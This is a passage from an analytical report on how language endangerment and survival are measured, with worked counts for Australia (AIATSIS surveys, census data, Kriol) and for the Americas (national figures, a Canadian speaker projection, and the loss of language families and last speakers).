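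Translating one scale's labels into another's is therefore risky. Mercator's *colour codes*, a conversion table for a website about minority languages, matches UNESCO's "vulnerable" with Ethnologue's "stable", whereas Lewis and Simons match "vulnerable" with "threatened". Catalogues can also disagree about the facts. The catalogue Glottolog lists Bahing, a language of Nepal, as nearly extinct, but Ethnologue lists it as stable.

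### Why children matter more than numbers

Neko has about 650 speakers, all in one village in Papua New Guinea, but each new generation learns it, so it isn't considered endangered. Domari, spoken in scattered communities across the Middle East and North Africa, has more than a quarter of a million speakers by the catalogues' figures. Most of them are elderly, and the language counts as severely endangered.

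The Catalogue's formula gives much less weight to the number of speakers. If the invented language had 40,000 speakers over the age of 50 instead of 400, with everything else unchanged, its score would fall only from 76 to 68 per cent. That seems right, because without new learners either group would disappear within about fifty years, though the larger one would have more time to find teachers and persuade young parents to change their minds.

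Loh and Harmon nevertheless defend grading languages by their number of speakers. They adapted the criteria of the Red List, the international register of threatened species, so that any language with fewer than 1,000 speakers is at least vulnerable. A landslide, an epidemic or a new road can threaten a village language even when parents are passing it on to all their children. They add that transmission can differ between places, or even between families, so a single grade for a whole language may be misleading. These are good reasons to record the number of speakers, but it is still necessary to find out whether children are learning the language, because one that no child learns will be lost unless somebody intervenes, even if nothing else goes wrong.

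### Counting languages or measuring their share

A count of the languages graded as living changes only when one loses its last speaker. Harmon and Loh point out that most of the world's languages could dwindle to a few speakers each without changing the count. Their Index of Linguistic Diversity is meant to detect this decline earlier by tracking each language's share of the population.

The calculation has three steps.

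1. For each language, divide the number of mother-tongue speakers (N) by the total population of the area (P) to get its share: F = N ÷ P.
2. Take the geometric mean of the shares by multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of languages: M = (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ)^(1/n).
3. Multiply last year's index by the ratio of this year's mean to last year's: I(this year) = I(last year) × M(this year) ÷ M(last year). The index for 1970 is 1.

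The geometric mean of the languages' shares falls when share shifts from small languages to large ones. Halving a tiny language's share has the same effect on it as halving a huge one's. An ordinary average would be useless here because, if everyone has exactly one mother tongue, the shares always add up to 1, and the average share of three languages is always a third.

In a hypothetical territory of 10,000 people, three languages have 100, 900 and 9,000 speakers. Their shares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9, and the geometric mean is 0.093. The population then doubles to 20,000 through immigration, and all the newcomers speak the largest language. The two smaller languages keep the same number of speakers, but their shares halve to 0.005 and 0.045, while the largest language's share rises to 0.95. Dividing the new mean, 0.060, by the old one gives an index of 0.64, a fall of 36 per cent, although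 no language has lost speakers. An index of the two smaller languages alone would have fallen by half.

Harmon and Loh applied the method to a random sample of 1,500 languages, using figures from nine editions of Ethnologue. They excluded 391 languages that lacked two separate figures to compare. Between 1970 and 2005 the world index fell by 20 per cent, mostly after 1988. Their regional indices, which covered only Indigenous languages, fell by 64 per cent in the Americas, 30 per cent in the Pacific including Australia, and nearly 20 per cent in Africa, but rose slightly in Eurasia. The 2014 update ran to 2009 and showed falls of about 30 per cent worldwide, about 75 per cent in both North and Latin America, and about 85 per cent in Australia. The two versions used different sets of languages and different regional boundaries, so the extra decline may not all have happened between 2005 and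 2009.

The index can fall without any shift to larger languages, as the example above shows, although Harmon and Loh describe a fall as a sign of such a shift. The world's population grew by roughly 76 per cent between 1970 and 2005, from about 3.7 billion to 6.5 billion, so a typical language whose share fell by 20 per cent must have gained speakers, by about 40 per cent. In the Americas, however, the population grew by about 70 per cent, which would have lowered the index to 0.59 if speaker numbers had held steady. It fell to 0.36, so the typical Indigenous language there probably lost nearly two-fifths of its speakers.

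The starting date is another limitation. Harmon and Loh chose 1970 because earlier figures were too sparse, and they stress that most of the world's linguistic diversity had already been lost by then. A language that lost its last speaker in 1850 has no effect on the index. A count is more useful for judging whether peoples survived colonisation, provided it starts from an estimated baseline at contact and separates the languages children still learn from those they don't. The index is better at showing whether small languages have recently been declining relative to their neighbours.

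### How many languages there are now

In 2025 Ethnologue listed 7,159 living languages and classed about 44 per cent of them as endangered. Other totals vary with the compilers' threshold for endangerment. In 2018 Frank Seifart and colleagues combined Ethnologue, UNESCO's atlas and the Catalogue of Endangered Languages and found about 3,660 endangered languages, just over half of those then living, according to the University of Amsterdam. Children still spoke about 950 of them, though in shrinking proportions. Loh and Harmon, using their Red List criteria and less complete data on decline, could class only about a quarter of languages as threatened. Differences between these totals are not evidence of a trend.

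Speakers are very unevenly distributed among languages. Loh and Harmon calculated that half of the world's languages have about 8 million speakers between them, roughly the population of London.

The Catalogue's compilers looked for actual cases of language loss and found that about one language had fallen silent every three months. Many articles instead repeat that a language dies every two weeks. Harmon and Loh trace that figure to the linguist Michael Krauss, who speculated in 1992 that half the world's languages were already moribund. Another writer then spread their expected loss over a century. Krauss could still be right about the future, because languages fall silent long after children stop learning them.

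### Where the figures go wrong

Many errors come from old surveys that have been given new dates. When Ethnologue has no new estimate for a language, it usually repeats the previous one. Four editions between 1969 and 1992 gave Canichana, a language of Bolivia, 25 speakers. One dated the figure to 1958, another dated it to 1968, and two gave no date, so a reader could easily conclude that the language had been stable for decades. The editions of 1978 and 1988 both cited a 1977 source for Guerrero Nahuatl, in Mexico, but the earlier one reported about 170,000 speakers and the later one about 85,000.

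Harmon and Loh removed the repeated and implausible figures they found, and they argue that the remaining overcounts and undercounts should roughly cancel out in a large sample. That may be too optimistic, since an out-of-date figure for a shrinking language is nearly always too high. Small samples are even less reliable. Their Australian index, based on only 20 languages, fell by 62 per cent between 1970 and 2005, but the fall was 47 per cent when they added census figures up to 2006.

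Relying on one informant per language is another common mistake. A surveyor who asks one elder whether the children still speak the language learns about that elder's family and perhaps the village, but the next valley may be different. The elder may also not know of speakers who moved away, or may not count a rival family's speech as correct enough. For eleven languages in Harmon and Loh's sample, one edition of Ethnologue listed no speakers and a later edition listed some. With only one informant, the surveyor also can't tell a dialect from a personal habit, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between one language and another. It is safer to ask several people of different ages in several places, and to ask about named households.

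Finally, researchers mean different things by "speaker". Some count only people who learned the language first, and others include fluent adult learners. Partial speakers include people who understand everything but answer in another language, and people who were fluent as children but have had nobody to speak it with for forty years. Some surveyors have reported a whole ethnic group as speakers. Changing the definition between surveys can create a false trend, as can changing what counts as a "strong" language, which has happened in Australia. Glottolog lists Fanagalo as extinct because it has no first-language speakers, although people in southern Africa's mines learn it as adults and use it daily.

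## A worked count for Australia

Official Australian figures can yield a language survival rate of about 5 per cent or about 70 per cent. The rate depends mainly on what counts as a language and how widely people must speak it for it to count as living.

### How many languages there were in 1788

The usual baseline for 1788, when British settlement began, is over 250 languages, comprising more than 800 dialects. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, gives both numbers in *Socio-economic outcome area 16*, part of its record of progress towards a national target for Indigenous languages.

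*A Quiet Language* (2026), a podcast from the public broadcaster SBS, reports that Australia has more than 250 First Nations languages, though "some people say there are up to 800". The two numbers count the same speech in different units, but they are easy to mistake for rival estimates.

Two other lists are longer, but neither is a count of languages. The Office for the Arts' *National Indigenous Languages Report* reproduces a map of 390 language, tribal or nation groups, and the AUSTLANG database holds about 1,200 names, many of them variants of one another.

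The figure of 250 is a minimum. AIATSIS's *National Indigenous Languages Survey Report 2005* (2005) refers to over 250 "known" languages, which leaves out any that disappeared before anyone recorded them. If the true number was 300, any survival rate based on 250 would be too high by a fifth.

### The four national surveys

The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS) has surveyed the country's languages four times. *Community, identity, wellbeing* (Marmion, Obata and Troy, 2014) reported the second survey, and the Office for the Arts published the main results of the third. *New data tracks strength and revival of First Nations languages* (Brennan, 2026) summarised the fourth, which came out in July 2026.

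| Survey | Languages in use | Strong languages | Languages in most danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2004–05) | About 145 | 18 | About 110 severely or critically endangered |
| Second (published 2014) | About 120 | About 13 | About 100 severely or critically endangered |
| Third (2018–19) | At least 123 | 12 traditional and 2 new | 60 with no speakers under 20 |
| Fourth (2025–26) | 177 | 45 | 24 with no users under 20 |

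A language can be "in use" with very few speakers. At the time of the second survey, Badimaya, a language of Western Australia, had one full speaker, who was over 60 and rarely used it. The totals for the third and fourth surveys also include languages that communities are reviving, and the fourth found 113 such languages.

The first three counts of strong languages suggest a decline, but its size is uncertain. Marmion and colleagues approached only organisations that were already running language activities. They received information on about 79 languages, and they advise caution in using their national estimates. The drop from 13 to 12 may not reflect a real decline, because AIATSIS left Tiwi off the third list on the grounds that the modern language has changed so much from the traditional one. With Tiwi, the total would have stayed at 13.

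The last column is even harder to compare across surveys. The 60 languages in the third survey include 17 with no speakers of any age. The 24 in the fourth have no young users at any level, and a child who has learned a few words at school may count as a user. The number of languages that no child speaks fluently is therefore probably much higher than 24.

### Why the rise from 14 to 45 is not a recovery

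In the first three surveys, a language counted as strong if all age groups used it, including all children, and every age group had fluent speakers. For the fourth survey, AIATSIS replaced this definition with five criteria, which the Productivity Commission lists.

1. More than 1,000 people speak or use the language, at any level.
2. A majority of the language group speaks or uses it, at any level.
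3. Each age group has more than 250 speakers or users.
4. More than 500 people can hold a conversation in it.
5. On average, people use it every day or almost every day in conversation, with small children, in ceremony, at home, at school, at work and in public.

If a language met most but not all of the criteria, AIATSIS discussed it with the survey respondent before deciding. This allowed for a community of fewer than 1,000 people in which nearly everyone speaks the language.

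The new test is easier to pass in one important way because it does not require all children to be fluent. A language that every adult speaks well but a third of the children speak haltingly could now count as strong.

The new definition is harder to meet in other respects. Anmatyerre, a language of central Australia, was on the third survey's list of strong languages. Marmion and colleagues had earlier recorded 920 full speakers: 322 aged under 20, 322 aged 20 to 39, 230 aged 40 to 59, and 46 aged 60 or over. Assuming the same age groups and no part-speakers, those numbers would fail the first criterion, and both older groups would fail the third. Whether Anmatyerre counted as strong would then be at AIATSIS's discretion. Since the new criteria could remove languages from the list as well as add them, the change of definition may not explain most of the rise.

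Counting varieties separately could explain much of it. Speakers of Pitjantjatjara and Ngaanyatjarra can understand each other, but they tend to regard their languages as different. Linguists treat both as varieties of the Western Desert language. AIATSIS sometimes grouped such varieties together in the earlier surveys, especially when assessing strength, but followed the communities' own divisions throughout the fourth.

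According to the Office for the Arts, the third survey's single entry for Western Desert covered 14 named varieties, and its entry for Yolŋu Matha, a group of varieties from the far north, covered more than 20. The 12 strong traditional languages contained about 50 named varieties, so listing each variety separately would have produced a total above 45 with no additional speakers. Some of those varieties are too small or too weak to pass the new test, so 50 is an upper limit, but separate listing could still account for most of the increase.

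The respondents also changed. AIATSIS collected 171 responses on 141 language varieties in the third survey and 269 on 178 languages in the fourth. Brennan reports that community-led responses covered 92 per cent of the languages, up from 26 per cent.

The old definition also makes it doubtful that 31 languages became strong in about seven years. Under that definition, a language that had lost a generation of speakers could not become strong again just because children started learning it. The adults who grew up without it would have to become fluent too, or the community would have to wait for the children to grow old.

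The Productivity Commission therefore says that the counts of strong languages in the third and fourth surveys are not directly comparable, and it uses 2025–26 as a new baseline. It thinks the numbers of languages in use may be comparable after allowing for differences in who responded. That allowance would have to be large, because AIATSIS received information on 37 more languages in the fourth survey than in the third, and the number in use rose by 54.

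### Dividing by the baseline

Dividing each survey figure by both baselines gives the following rates.

| Figure | Divided by 250 | Divided by 800 | Do the units match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 strong traditional languages (third survey) | 5% | 2% | Yes, with 250 |
| 13 strong (second) | 5% | 2% | Yes, with 250 |
| 18 strong (first) | 7% | 2% | Yes, with 250 |
| 45 strong (fourth) | 18% | 6% | No |
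| 120 in use (second) | 48% | 15% | Roughly, with 250 |
| 123 in use (third) | 49% | 15% | Roughly, with 250 |
| 145 in use (first) | 58% | 18% | Roughly, with 250 |
| 177 in use (fourth) | 71% | 22% | No |

The highest rate, 71 per cent, is invalid. Its numerator counts Pitjantjatjara and Ngaanyatjarra separately, but its denominator counts the whole Western Desert language once. Counting separately for 1788 as well would give far more than 250 languages. The 18 per cent rate for strong languages has the same fault.

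Dividing the fourth survey's figures by 800 dialects compares more similar units, but it counts hundreds of dialects as lost when nobody reported on them. AIATSIS received answers about only 178 languages. Communities also do not regard every dialect as a separate language. The smallest rates in the table, around 2 per cent, come from dividing languages by dialects and are no better than the 71 per cent figure.

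The correct numerator for strong languages is 12, not the third survey's total of 14, because two of the 14 did not exist in 1788 and so were not among the baseline 250. Using all 14 would give 6 per cent. The 177 languages in use also include some new ones.

That leaves two defensible rates. About 5 per cent of the languages spoken at contact were still passing fully to children in 2018–19, and roughly half still had some speakers or learners. The second rate is less certain, because even the early surveys sometimes divided languages as the communities did. Both rates are national averages and don't describe Tasmania, where all the original languages lost their fluent speakers.

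### The census as a second check

The Australian census asks what language other than English each person speaks at home. In 2016 people named about 159 Indigenous languages. AIATSIS grouped those that are mutually intelligible and judged that they amounted to at least 112 languages. The first count is 64 per cent of the baseline of 250 languages and the second is 45 per cent, although both come from the same census answers. The 45 per cent figure is better because it uses the same units as the baseline, and it is close to the surveys' estimate of about half.

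The census also has weaknesses. People assess themselves, so someone who knows twenty words can report speaking a language. It also undercounts some languages, because the form accepts only one besides English, even from people who speak several. Languages are coded to a fixed list, which had 217 entries in 2016, and a language needs at least three reported speakers to get its own entry.

Changes to the list can alter the result. National Indigenous Times' *Increase in Indigenous languages counted, extra engagement in remote communities* reported that the 2026 census would collect data on 45 more languages, bringing the number to almost 200. If the next total is higher than 159, the longer list will be the first explanation to rule out.

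### Setting the languages beside the people

In 2016 about 64,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people reported speaking an Indigenous language at home. That was about 10 per cent of the Indigenous population, down from 16 per cent in 1991.

The share could have fallen even if the number of speakers did not. The Australian Bureau of Statistics attributes part of the growth in the Indigenous population to people becoming more likely to identify as Indigenous. If most people who newly identify grew up speaking English, they lower the percentage even if no family has given up its language.

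Comparing today's speakers with those of 1788 is harder because researchers disagree widely about how many people lived in Australia then. In the 1930s the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown suggested 250,000 to 300,000 only as a minimum, but his estimate influenced later work for decades. In 1980 L. R. Smith put the absolute minimum at 315,000. Archaeological finds suggested that the continent could have supported 750,000 people, and other estimates went above a million.

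In September 2026 a team led by the archaeologist Alan Williams published a median estimate of 2.22 million. Dockrill (2026), in *Australia's Indigenous Population Was 7 Times Larger Than Estimated, Study Finds*, explains that the team combined two sets of computer models, two genetic reconstructions and an analysis of archaeological radiocarbon dates. The researchers consider more than one million probable, two to three million more likely, and more than five million possible. According to Torre (2026), in *New research reveals pre-colonial Indigenous population much larger than previously thought*, part of the work modelled how many people the environment could support. Such a model may overestimate the population if actual numbers were well below that limit. But Radcliffe-Brown produced his figures more than 140 years after settlement began and acknowledged that they did not account for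 deaths from disease and violence. A population above one million now seems much easier to defend than 300,000, though the 2.22 million should not be taken as exact.

Practically everyone in Australia in 1788 spoke an Australian language. The number of speakers in 2016 was therefore about 21 per cent of the number at contact if the population in 1788 was 300,000, but only about 3 per cent if it was 2.22 million, the newer estimate. On that estimate, the number of languages has fallen proportionally much less than the number of speakers.

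The number of Indigenous people has recovered much further than the number of speakers. By 1861 only about 177,000 to 193,000 remained. According to the CAUL OER Collective, the 2021 census counted 812,728 Indigenous people, about 37 per cent of the newer 1788 estimate of 2.22 million. Official estimates are higher than the census count, and The New Daily (2024) reported a population of over one million. That would be less than half of the newer 1788 estimate but more than three times Radcliffe-Brown's.

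The population figures also cast doubt on the 1,000-speaker criterion. If Australia had 300,000 people in 1788, the average language had about 1,200 speakers and the average dialect about 375. Many communities divide their languages more finely than linguists do, so many healthy languages might have failed the criterion before colonists arrived. If the population was 2.22 million, the averages were about 8,900 and 2,800, and far more languages would have passed.

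### Kriol and Yumplatok

In the Australian surveys, a new language is one that has formed since 1788 from contact between speakers of traditional languages and speakers of English or other languages. The two largest are Kriol, spoken across much of northern Australia, and Yumplatok, or Torres Strait Creole, from the islands between Australia and New Guinea. Both grew out of pidgins, simplified forms of speech that people used when they had no language in common. In some places, children grew up speaking a pidgin and made it into a full language. This had happened in the Roper River valley by 1908 at the latest.

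Many Kriol words come from English, but the grammar is different. The Office for the Arts gives the example "Main braja bin faindim Moli jeya la bush", which means "My brother found Molly in the bush". An English speaker might guess the meaning of the written sentence but might not be able to follow a conversation.

In the 2016 census, 7,105 Indigenous people reported speaking Kriol and 6,000 Yumplatok, more than for any single traditional language on the census list. Together they made up nearly a quarter of those who named a particular Indigenous language. The true numbers are probably much higher, since estimates for new languages of this kind run to 20,000 or 30,000 speakers. Reported numbers for these new languages have risen since 2001, while those for some traditional languages have fallen. Part of the rise may be because people have become more willing to name a new language on an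 official form.

A census can badly undercount a new language such as Gurindji Kriol, which mixes Kriol with the traditional language Gurindji. A survey by the linguist Felicity Meakins suggests that Gurindji Kriol has about 1,000 speakers. In the 2016 census only three people reported speaking it, although the name was available, and about 400 reported Gurindji. Some of those 400 may well have been speaking the mixed language, in which case the census undercounted Gurindji Kriol and overcounted Gurindji.

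Whether new languages count as survival depends on what the measurer decides must last. If it is the languages spoken in 1788, Kriol counts as a replacement. A child who learns Kriol at home and never learns her grandmother's language has gone through language shift, just as she would have with English. This is true even if Kriol did not displace the older language in her family. The Office for the Arts considers it unclear whether the growth of new languages affects the use of traditional ones.

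If survival means that a community still brings up its children in a language of its own, Kriol is good evidence of survival. Babies learn it from their parents, and it is not the colonists' language. It would also do well under Patten's test, which depends on who controls the children's upbringing and allows a culture's content to change.

The case is weaker for each people taken separately. Kriol is spreading, and peoples who once had different languages may now share it. It can then distinguish them from English speakers but not from one another. The case is stronger for Gurindji Kriol, because it is closely tied to one people and keeps part of their older language.

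Indigenous Australians do not agree about this either. Marmion and colleagues asked 288 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about their languages. Nearly all wanted the traditional languages to be strong in the future, but they differed on the new ones.

New languages are best reported separately from the survival rate. For 2018–19, that means 12 strong traditional languages out of more than 250, plus two strong new ones. If the two groups were combined, the growth of Kriol could offset the loss of a language that existed in 1788. Omitting new languages entirely would treat thousands of Kriol-speaking children as if they had grown up speaking English.

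## A worked count for the Americas

A single survival rate for the Americas would mean little, because governments count different things in different years and the effects of colonisation varied widely by region. The regional differences are clearest in how many languages children still learn. In 1992 Michael Krauss estimated that children were no longer learning 149 (80 per cent) of the 187 Indigenous languages then spoken in the United States and Canada. He estimated the same for 50 of 300 languages in Mexico and Central America, and 110 of 400 in South America.

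The figures for the south were rough, and the situation there has probably worsened since. *Revitalización de Lenguas Indígenas* (2020), a report from FILAC, an intergovernmental fund for Latin America's Indigenous peoples, reports more than 550 Indigenous languages in the region and describes a third of them as severely threatened. More and more parents speak only Spanish or Portuguese to their children, and in many communities everyone who still speaks the Indigenous language is over 40.

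### Five countries

Linguists usually estimate that nearly 300 languages were spoken north of Mexico at European contact. Krauss's 187 living languages would be about 62 per cent of that number, and the 38 that children were still learning about 13 per cent. For the United States alone, he later counted 175 living languages, only 20 of which children were learning. In surveys between 2006 and 2010, the US Census Bureau found about 370,000 people who spoke a Native North American language at home, nearly half of them Navajo speakers. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, so there were about 4 speakers for every 100 of them, or about 10 for every 100 of the 3.7 million who gave no other race.

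Canada has lost few languages completely. In 1998 Mary Jane Norris of Statistics Canada wrote that about 50 were still in use and that nearly ten had died out over the previous century or more. That gives a baseline of about 60 and a survival rate of about 83 per cent. Statistics Canada's *Celebrating Indigenous languages in Canada* (2025) gives a higher figure of more than 70 living languages, but the agency's list grew from 35 entries in 2001 to 74 in 2021 mainly because it began to use more specific names, not because new languages were discovered. In 2021, 237,420 Indigenous people, about one in eight, could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. Statistics Canada's *Indigenous Peoples Thematic Series* reports that this number had fallen since 2016.

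Mexico's official catalogue lists 68 "groupings" of languages and 364 variants. A variant must differ in structure and vocabulary from others in its grouping, and its speakers must regard it as part of their identity. Many variants are therefore dialects in the usual sense, though speakers of some cannot understand one another. In 2012 the national language institute graded the variants by risk, partly by how many children spoke them, and judged 185 of the 364 to be in no immediate danger. The 2020 census found about 7.4 million speakers of Indigenous languages and 23.2 million people who identified as Indigenous. Mexico has no generally accepted baseline, because early Spanish records of the north often give little more than a group's name.

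Brazil may have had about 1,200 languages in 1500, an estimate that the linguist Aryon Rodrigues extrapolated from areas that early writers had described. FILAC puts the present number at 150 to 186, or 12 to 16 per cent of that estimate. *2022 Census* (Peters and Loschi 2025), an article for the Brazilian statistics agency IBGE, reports 295, but this total includes languages with a single reported speaker and probably some that linguists would class as varieties of others. Using 295 would raise the share to 25 per cent, but this seems to repeat the Australian mistake of counting today's languages more finely than those of the past.

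IBGE found 1,694,836 Indigenous people and 474,856 speakers aged two and over. Latin American Post's *Brazil Counts Its Indigenous Nations and Finds a Larger Country* describes a revision of the results that lowered the population count by about 1,300.

Brazil's youngest Indigenous children are more likely to speak an Indigenous language than older people are. Subtracting the 433,980 speakers aged five and over from the total number of speakers leaves about 41,000 aged two to four. Judging by IBGE's percentages, there were about 104,000 Indigenous children of that age, so roughly 39 per cent of them spoke an Indigenous language, compared with 28.5 per cent of Indigenous people aged five and over. The most likely reason is that families on Indigenous Lands, the territories reserved for Indigenous peoples, have more children than those in towns. These children won't necessarily keep the language.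 IBGE found that people tend to add Portuguese at home from about the age of 15, when they need it for school and work.

In Peru, the Andean case, FILAC counts 48 languages. Official lists also include roughly three dozen extinct ones, so fewer than 60 per cent of the recorded languages have survived. The true rate must be lower because some languages vanished unrecorded. In the 2017 census, about 26 per cent of the population identified as Indigenous and 17 per cent spoke an Indigenous language. Most of those speakers use Quechua, which the Incas and later the Spanish friars spread through the Andes. The number of people who reported Quechua as their mother tongue rose by about half a million between 2007 and 2017.

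| Country | Languages at contact | Living languages | Indigenous population | Speakers | Speakers per 100 Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly 300, including Canada's | About 175 (1990s) | 9.7 million (2020) | 370,000 (2006–10) | 4 |
| Canada | About 60 | About 50 (1998) | 1.8 million (2021) | 237,420 (2021) | 13 |
| Mexico | No accepted figure | 68 groupings | 23.2 million (2020) | 7.4 million (2020) | 32 |
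| Brazil | About 1,200 | 150–186 | 1.69 million (2022) | 474,856 (2022) | 28 |
| Peru | More than 80 | 48 | 26% of the country (2017) | 17% of the country (2017) | 65 |

Canada has the highest survival rate for Indigenous languages but the second-lowest proportion of Indigenous people who speak one. Brazil has lost most of its Indigenous languages, yet its Indigenous people are twice as likely as Canada's to speak one. Part of Canada's lead comes from its baseline, which leaves out any language that vanished before anyone recorded it. The rest of the difference is real, since the survival rate counts a language with six elderly speakers the same as a widely spoken one such as Quechua.

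The last column also depends on who identifies as Indigenous. The Indigenous population rose by about 87 per cent in the United States between 2010 and 2020 and by 89 per cent in Brazil between 2010 and 2022, far more than births could explain. In the United States, a redesigned census question accounts for much of the rise. In Brazil, IBGE's Marta Antunes thinks that many people had hidden their origins because of racism and now feel able to declare them. The number of Indigenous-language speakers aged five and over in Brazil rose by 48 per cent over the same period, but their share of the Indigenous population fell from 37 to 28.5 per cent. On Indigenous Lands, the share rose from 57 to 63 per cent. The national share therefore fell more because of changes in who identified as Indigenous than because families gave up their languages.

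### A projection for Canada

*Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada's Indigenous languages* (Boissonneault, Tallman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many people will speak 27 of these languages in 2101. The 27 make up fewer than half of Canada's Indigenous languages but have more than 97 per cent of the speakers. Some of them are groups of related languages, such as Cree.

A speaker here is someone who learned the language first, at home in childhood, and still understands it. The data come from the censuses of 2001, 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021. The method has four steps.

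1. Follow each age group through the censuses. Speakers aged 0 to 4 in 2001 should reappear as 5 to 9 in 2006 and as 20 to 24 in 2021. Adding back those who probably died in between gives up to five estimates of the same group's size in 2001. The spread of the estimates shows how unreliable the data are, so the starting population is a range of possible values and not a single number.
2. Estimate how many children each adult speaker raises in the language. The formula is (10.65 − 12.55 × p) × C ÷ W, where C is the number of speakers under five, W is the number aged 15 to 49, and p is the proportion of W aged 25 to 34.
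3. Extend the trend in that number from 1981–2001 up to 2046, then hold it constant.
4. Simulate the population in five-year steps. In each step, every speaker has some chance of dying and some chance of having a child who will speak the language. Repeat the whole procedure 3,000 times with different random draws.

A language with 1,000 speakers aged 15 to 49, 30 per cent of them aged 25 to 34, and 100 speakers under five would score (10.65 − 3.765) × 0.1, or about 0.69. Because the formula includes both men and women, a score of about 1 keeps the number of speakers steady. At 0.69, each generation is nearly a third smaller than the last.

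The risk that a language will be sleeping by a given year is the percentage of simulations in which it has no speakers by then. The table gives the results for 12 of the 27 languages, with the median of the simulations for 2101.

| Language | Speakers in 2001 | Speakers in 2101 | Risk of no speakers in 2101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisga'a | 506 | 0 | 95% |
| Wolastoqewi | 442 | 0 | 83% |
| Haida | 73 | 0 | 74% |
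| Tsimshian | 252 | 0 | 65% |
| Ktunaxa | 101 | 0 | 62% |
| Gitxsan | 889 | 9 | 7% |
| Blackfoot | 2,875 | 59 | 0% |
| Ojibwa languages | 17,954 | 1,130 | 0% |
| Cree languages | 63,708 | 27,648 | 0% |
| Innu-Naskapi | 8,690 | 11,678 | 0% |
| Atikamekw | 4,230 | 9,276 | 0% |
| Inuktitut | 25,846 | 59,811 | 0% |

Sixteen of the 27 languages would lose more than 90 per cent of their speakers over the century, and five have a more than even chance of having none left. Only Inuktitut, Atikamekw and Innu-Naskapi would end with more speakers than they had at the start. The total for all 27 would fall by just 18 per cent, from about 163,000 to 134,000, because growth in these three would offset much of the loss elsewhere. By 2101 the nine languages that were largest in 2001 would have 99.6 per cent of all speakers.

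Nisga'a had seven times as many speakers as Haida in 2001 but is more likely to lose all of them. Nisga'a adults were raising fewer than 0.01 child speakers each, whereas Atikamekw adults were raising 1.9. Blackfoot is almost certain to have speakers in 2101, but in a quarter of the simulations all of them are 50 or older, so the language could lose its last speakers early in the next century.

Boissonneault and colleagues assume that only parents pass a language on and that a child who learns it keeps it for life. They leave out anyone who learns it at school, in an evening class or from a grandparent whose own children never spoke it. A projection of zero Haida speakers therefore means that nobody will have grown up speaking it with their parents, though there could still be fluent adults who learned it later. The assumption that people keep their first language, on the other hand, overcounts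 speakers, because those with nobody to talk to often lose some of it.

Another weakness is that the trend in transmission is based on children born by 2001. Later censuses improve the estimates of how many such children there were, but they don't show whether parents have since become more or less likely to use the language. The projection matched the census counts reasonably well, with 77 per cent of them falling within ranges meant to contain 80 per cent, though it did less well for the youngest and oldest speakers. Boissonneault and colleagues present their results as what could happen if past trends continue, which seems the right way to read them. Their count of languages at risk is probably too low for Canada as a whole, because the languages they had to leave out are mostly small.

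The projection also shows how long a language can last after children stop learning it. An earlier forecast by the linguist Gary Simons assumed that languages whose youngest speakers are elderly would all be sleeping by 2033. In the Canadian simulations, no language reaches even a 10 per cent risk until 2066. This is because a few speakers in each small community are younger than the usual grades suggest, and some of them will live to be very old.

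### Losing a whole family of languages

A language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor, as Spanish and Italian descend from Latin. A language with no known relatives is called an isolate and counts as a family of one. Haida and Ktunaxa are isolates, so if the Canadian projection is right, two families will probably lose their last first-language speakers by about 2101. A third family, made up of Tsimshian, Nisga'a and Gitxsan, would have about eight speakers left.

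Michigan Public's *Cristina Calderón, Chile's last known Yaghan speaker, dies at 93* (2022) reported the death of the last known native speaker of Yaghan, a language isolate from the islands around Cape Horn. According to the Catalogue of Endangered Languages, about 100 of the world's roughly 420 language families, counting isolates, no longer have any speakers.

Larger language families can disappear one language at a time. The last fluent speaker of Caddo, a language now associated with Oklahoma, died in 2025. Lowenthal (2025), in *Last fluent speaker of Caddo is dead*, a message to a mailing list on American English, pointed readers to a report on plans to keep the language alive. The last fluent speaker of Wichita, a related language, died in 2016. Pawnee and Arikara, the only other languages in the family to survive into this century, have very few fluent speakers, if any.

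The number of language isolates can rise as languages disappear. The UNICEF-supported survey *Atlas sociolingüístico de pueblos indígenas en América Latina* (Albó, Argüelles and colleagues, 2009) points out that when all but one of a family's languages die out, the remaining one becomes an isolate.

For linguists, losing a whole language family is worse than losing one language from a large family. If Italian vanished without a trace, they could still work out a good deal about it from Spanish and French, but Yaghan has no related language to work from. For the people concerned, the loss is much the same either way. If they try to revive their language, however, they can fill gaps in old word lists by looking at how a related language works, which the Yaghan cannot do.

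### The last speaker of Hupa

Reports that someone was the last speaker of a language need checking. Verdena Parker, an elder of the Hoopa Valley Tribe in northern California, died in March 2026 at the age of 90. The Wikipedia article *Verdena Parker* gives the date as 7 March and calls her the last fluent speaker of Hupa. In the Hoopa Valley Tribe's *Verdena Parker Commemoration*, her family describes her as one of the few remaining traditional speakers. In an earlier UC Davis article about her recordings, *Saving an Endangered Language*, a linguist who worked with her said it was hard to know how many fluent speakers there were, but "probably just a handful". The safest conclusion is that she was one of the last fluent speakers of Hupa, and perhaps the last.

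Parker had stopped using Hupa in everyday conversation long before that. Her grandmother brought her up speaking it, while other children of her generation went to boarding schools. When Parker started school and a teacher asked her name, she didn't answer because she knew no English. As an adult she spoke Hupa with her mother every day until her mother died in the late 1990s, and then realised she had nobody left to speak it with regularly. She spent much of the rest of her life recording and teaching the language, and helped to found a nursery where children hear it from younger women she had taught. A count limited to fluent first-language speakers would show a few before her death and fewer, or none, after it, and would leave out the younger women.

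The Yurok, who live next to the Hupa, went through something similar in 2013, when Archie Thompson died. The Los Angeles Times' *Archie Thompson dies at 93; Yurok elder kept tribal tongue alive* (2013) described him as the last known active speaker who had grown up with the language. The tribal chairman, Thompson's son-in-law, said that "our language … truly gives us our identity as Yurok people". At the time the tribe had nearly 6,000 members, more than any other in California.

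### Peoples who speak only Spanish or Portuguese

If a people ended when its language did, the Yurok would have nearly ended in 2013, and many peoples in Latin America would already be gone. Albó and colleagues listed peoples as well as languages so that those who had lost their language would stay on record. They found 522 peoples and 420 languages in use. By their count, 47 of the peoples now speak only Spanish (48 in one passage) and 55 only Portuguese, which makes about 102, or nearly one in five of the 522. They give 15 per cent because they divide by 665, a total that counts a people once for each country it lives in.

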